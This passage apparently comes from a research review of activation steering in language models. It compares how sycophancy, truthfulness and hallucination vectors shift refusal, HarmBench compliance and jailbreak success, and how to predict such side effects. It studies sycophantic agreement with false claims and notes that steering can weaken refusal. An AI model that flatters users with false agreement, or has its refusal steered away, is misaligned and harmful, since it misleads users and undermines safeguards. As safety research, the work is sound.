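The side effects are small, but the starting rates could have hidden some of them. Before steering, the Qwen3-30B model agreed with nearly all true claims and almost no false ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues increased agreement with false claims when agreement with true claims had almost no room to rise, and reduced agreement with true claims when agreement with false claims had almost no room to fall. Both experiments would therefore look selective even if one mechanism drove both kinds of agreement.

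A harder test avoids much of this problem. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies to TruthfulQA questions where the user suggested an answer. Steering false agreement changed that behavior 4.5 times as much as it changed the most affected other behavior. For true agreement, the ratio was 2.9. These ratios support separate directions, though less dramatically than the arithmetic results.

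The result was mixed in longer conversations where the user kept pressing a false assumption. Steering toward false agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, while steering toward true agreement made it give in 0.02 turns earlier. But both had similar effects on how often the model changed its position, adding 0.14 and 0.10 changes per conversation, respectively.

Vennemeyer and colleagues did not look at individual heads, so the three behaviors could use the same heads while differing in direction. Their results also make side effects harder to compare between studies, because one team's "sycophancy vector" may contain mostly agreement and another's mostly praise, and the two could affect refusal differently.

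### From sycophancy to truthfulness and refusal

An informal 2023 experiment gave an early sign that steering sycophancy could affect truthfulness. A researcher used opinion questions to build a sycophancy vector for Llama-2-7B, taking the average activations at a late layer for answers that agreed with the user and subtracting the average for answers that disagreed. Adding this vector made the model's answers to TruthfulQA less truthful, and subtracting it made them more truthful. For example, the model wrongly said that a penny dropped from the Empire State Building would kill a person with the vector added, but not with it subtracted.

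The TruthfulQA questions contained no user opinion to agree with, so the result suggested that sycophancy and common misconceptions shared a direction. But a reader of the experiment pointed out that the vector might instead have changed how much the model relied on earlier text, because the prompts used to build it put a description of the user before the question. The researcher had also used a base model, not a chat model.

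Conversely, steering toward truthfulness does not always reduce sycophancy. Genadi and colleagues tested truthful directions in a different model with different prompts, and these directions improved accuracy without reducing sycophancy.

The sign of a side effect can also depend on when the engineer adds the vector. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) added hallucination or sycophancy vectors while fine-tuning three models on examples of the same trait, then removed the vectors before testing. This method is meant to reduce how much of the trait the weights learn, because the vector already supplies it during training.

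Applying the hallucination vector at full strength cut the share of harmful requests answered on the HarmBench test from 61% to 22% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 91% to 6% in Qwen2.5-14B. Hallucination fell much less and stayed at 70% or above. Steering against false answers therefore strengthened refusal in these models, whereas steering toward truth weakened it in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments.

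Much of this difference may come from the training. Fine-tuning on hallucination examples seems to have damaged refusal, and the vector may have prevented some of that damage. Tang and colleagues did not report a control with a random vector, which would show whether the hallucination direction itself mattered. The first-order formula does not cover this case, because the vector is absent during testing and only the changed weights remain.

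The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, the share of harmful requests answered on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the HarmBench share fell and XSTest compliance rose. Each result comes from a single run without a confidence interval, so differences this small could be noise.

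### Does similarity between directions predict side effects?

Li, Fastowski and colleagues provide the best evidence that steering one behavior can shift others predictably. For one type of jailbreak attack, a steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the variation in how steering changed the attack's success in five of their six models. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, it explained only 2%. The correlation and p-value for that model imply that the analysis used about nine vectors, so even the strong results may depend on a few behaviors.

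They also removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, and this consistently reduced its effect on jailbreaks. An engineer steering heads could do something similar with refusal's gradient:

$$v_h' = v_h - \frac{\langle g_h, v_h \rangle}{\langle g_h, g_h \rangle}\, g_h$$

This makes the predicted first-order effect on refusal exactly zero. Large steps could still cause the errors described above, and the corrected vector may point partly outside the dimensions the head can write to.

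A much broader study, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026), found that similarity between directions was a poor predictor of side effects. It steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B along about 50 directions each, at five strengths per direction, and used another model to score every reply on 67 behaviors. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered direction and measured behavior showed a statistically significant side effect. Random directions had almost no effect.

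The cosine between two directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several alternative similarity measures explained 23%. Noise is unlikely to be the main reason these figures are low, because side effects measured on two separate sets of prompts correlated at 0.73 to 0.86. Behavior also changed almost linearly with steering strength over the range tested, which supports using a linear approximation for moderate steps.

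Cosine similarity fails to predict side effects partly because they are not symmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict both effects correctly for these pairs.

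The first-order formula allows this asymmetry. Suppose behaviors A and B have steering vectors $v_A = (1, 0)$ and $v_B = (0.6, 0.8)$, which have a cosine of 0.6. Let their gradients be $g_A = (1, -1)$ and $g_B = (1, 1)$. Each vector strengthens its own behavior. Steering A also raises B, since $\langle g_B, v_A \rangle = 1$, but steering B lowers A, since $\langle g_A, v_B \rangle = -0.2$.

Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and the change in refusal. This conflicts with the jailbreak results, possibly because the prompts differed. Li, Fastowski and colleagues used harmful requests combined with an attack, so modest steering could change whether the model refused. Ong and colleagues mixed borderline requests with ordinary ones, such as booking a flight, which the model is unlikely to refuse with or without steering. Refusal's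 gradient could be large and close to the refusal direction on the jailbreak prompts, but small or differently oriented on the mixed set. Testing the same vectors on both kinds of prompt would show whether this explanation is right.

Ong and colleagues made better predictions by estimating how a steering vector would change as it passed through later layers, then using a probe to read its effect on each behavior. They learned both steps from unsteered text. If the estimated change between layers is linear, their prediction has the same form as the first-order one, but replaces the gradient with the probe's direction traced back to the steered layer. Their method correctly predicted whether a behavior would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of the cases it flagged as major side effects.
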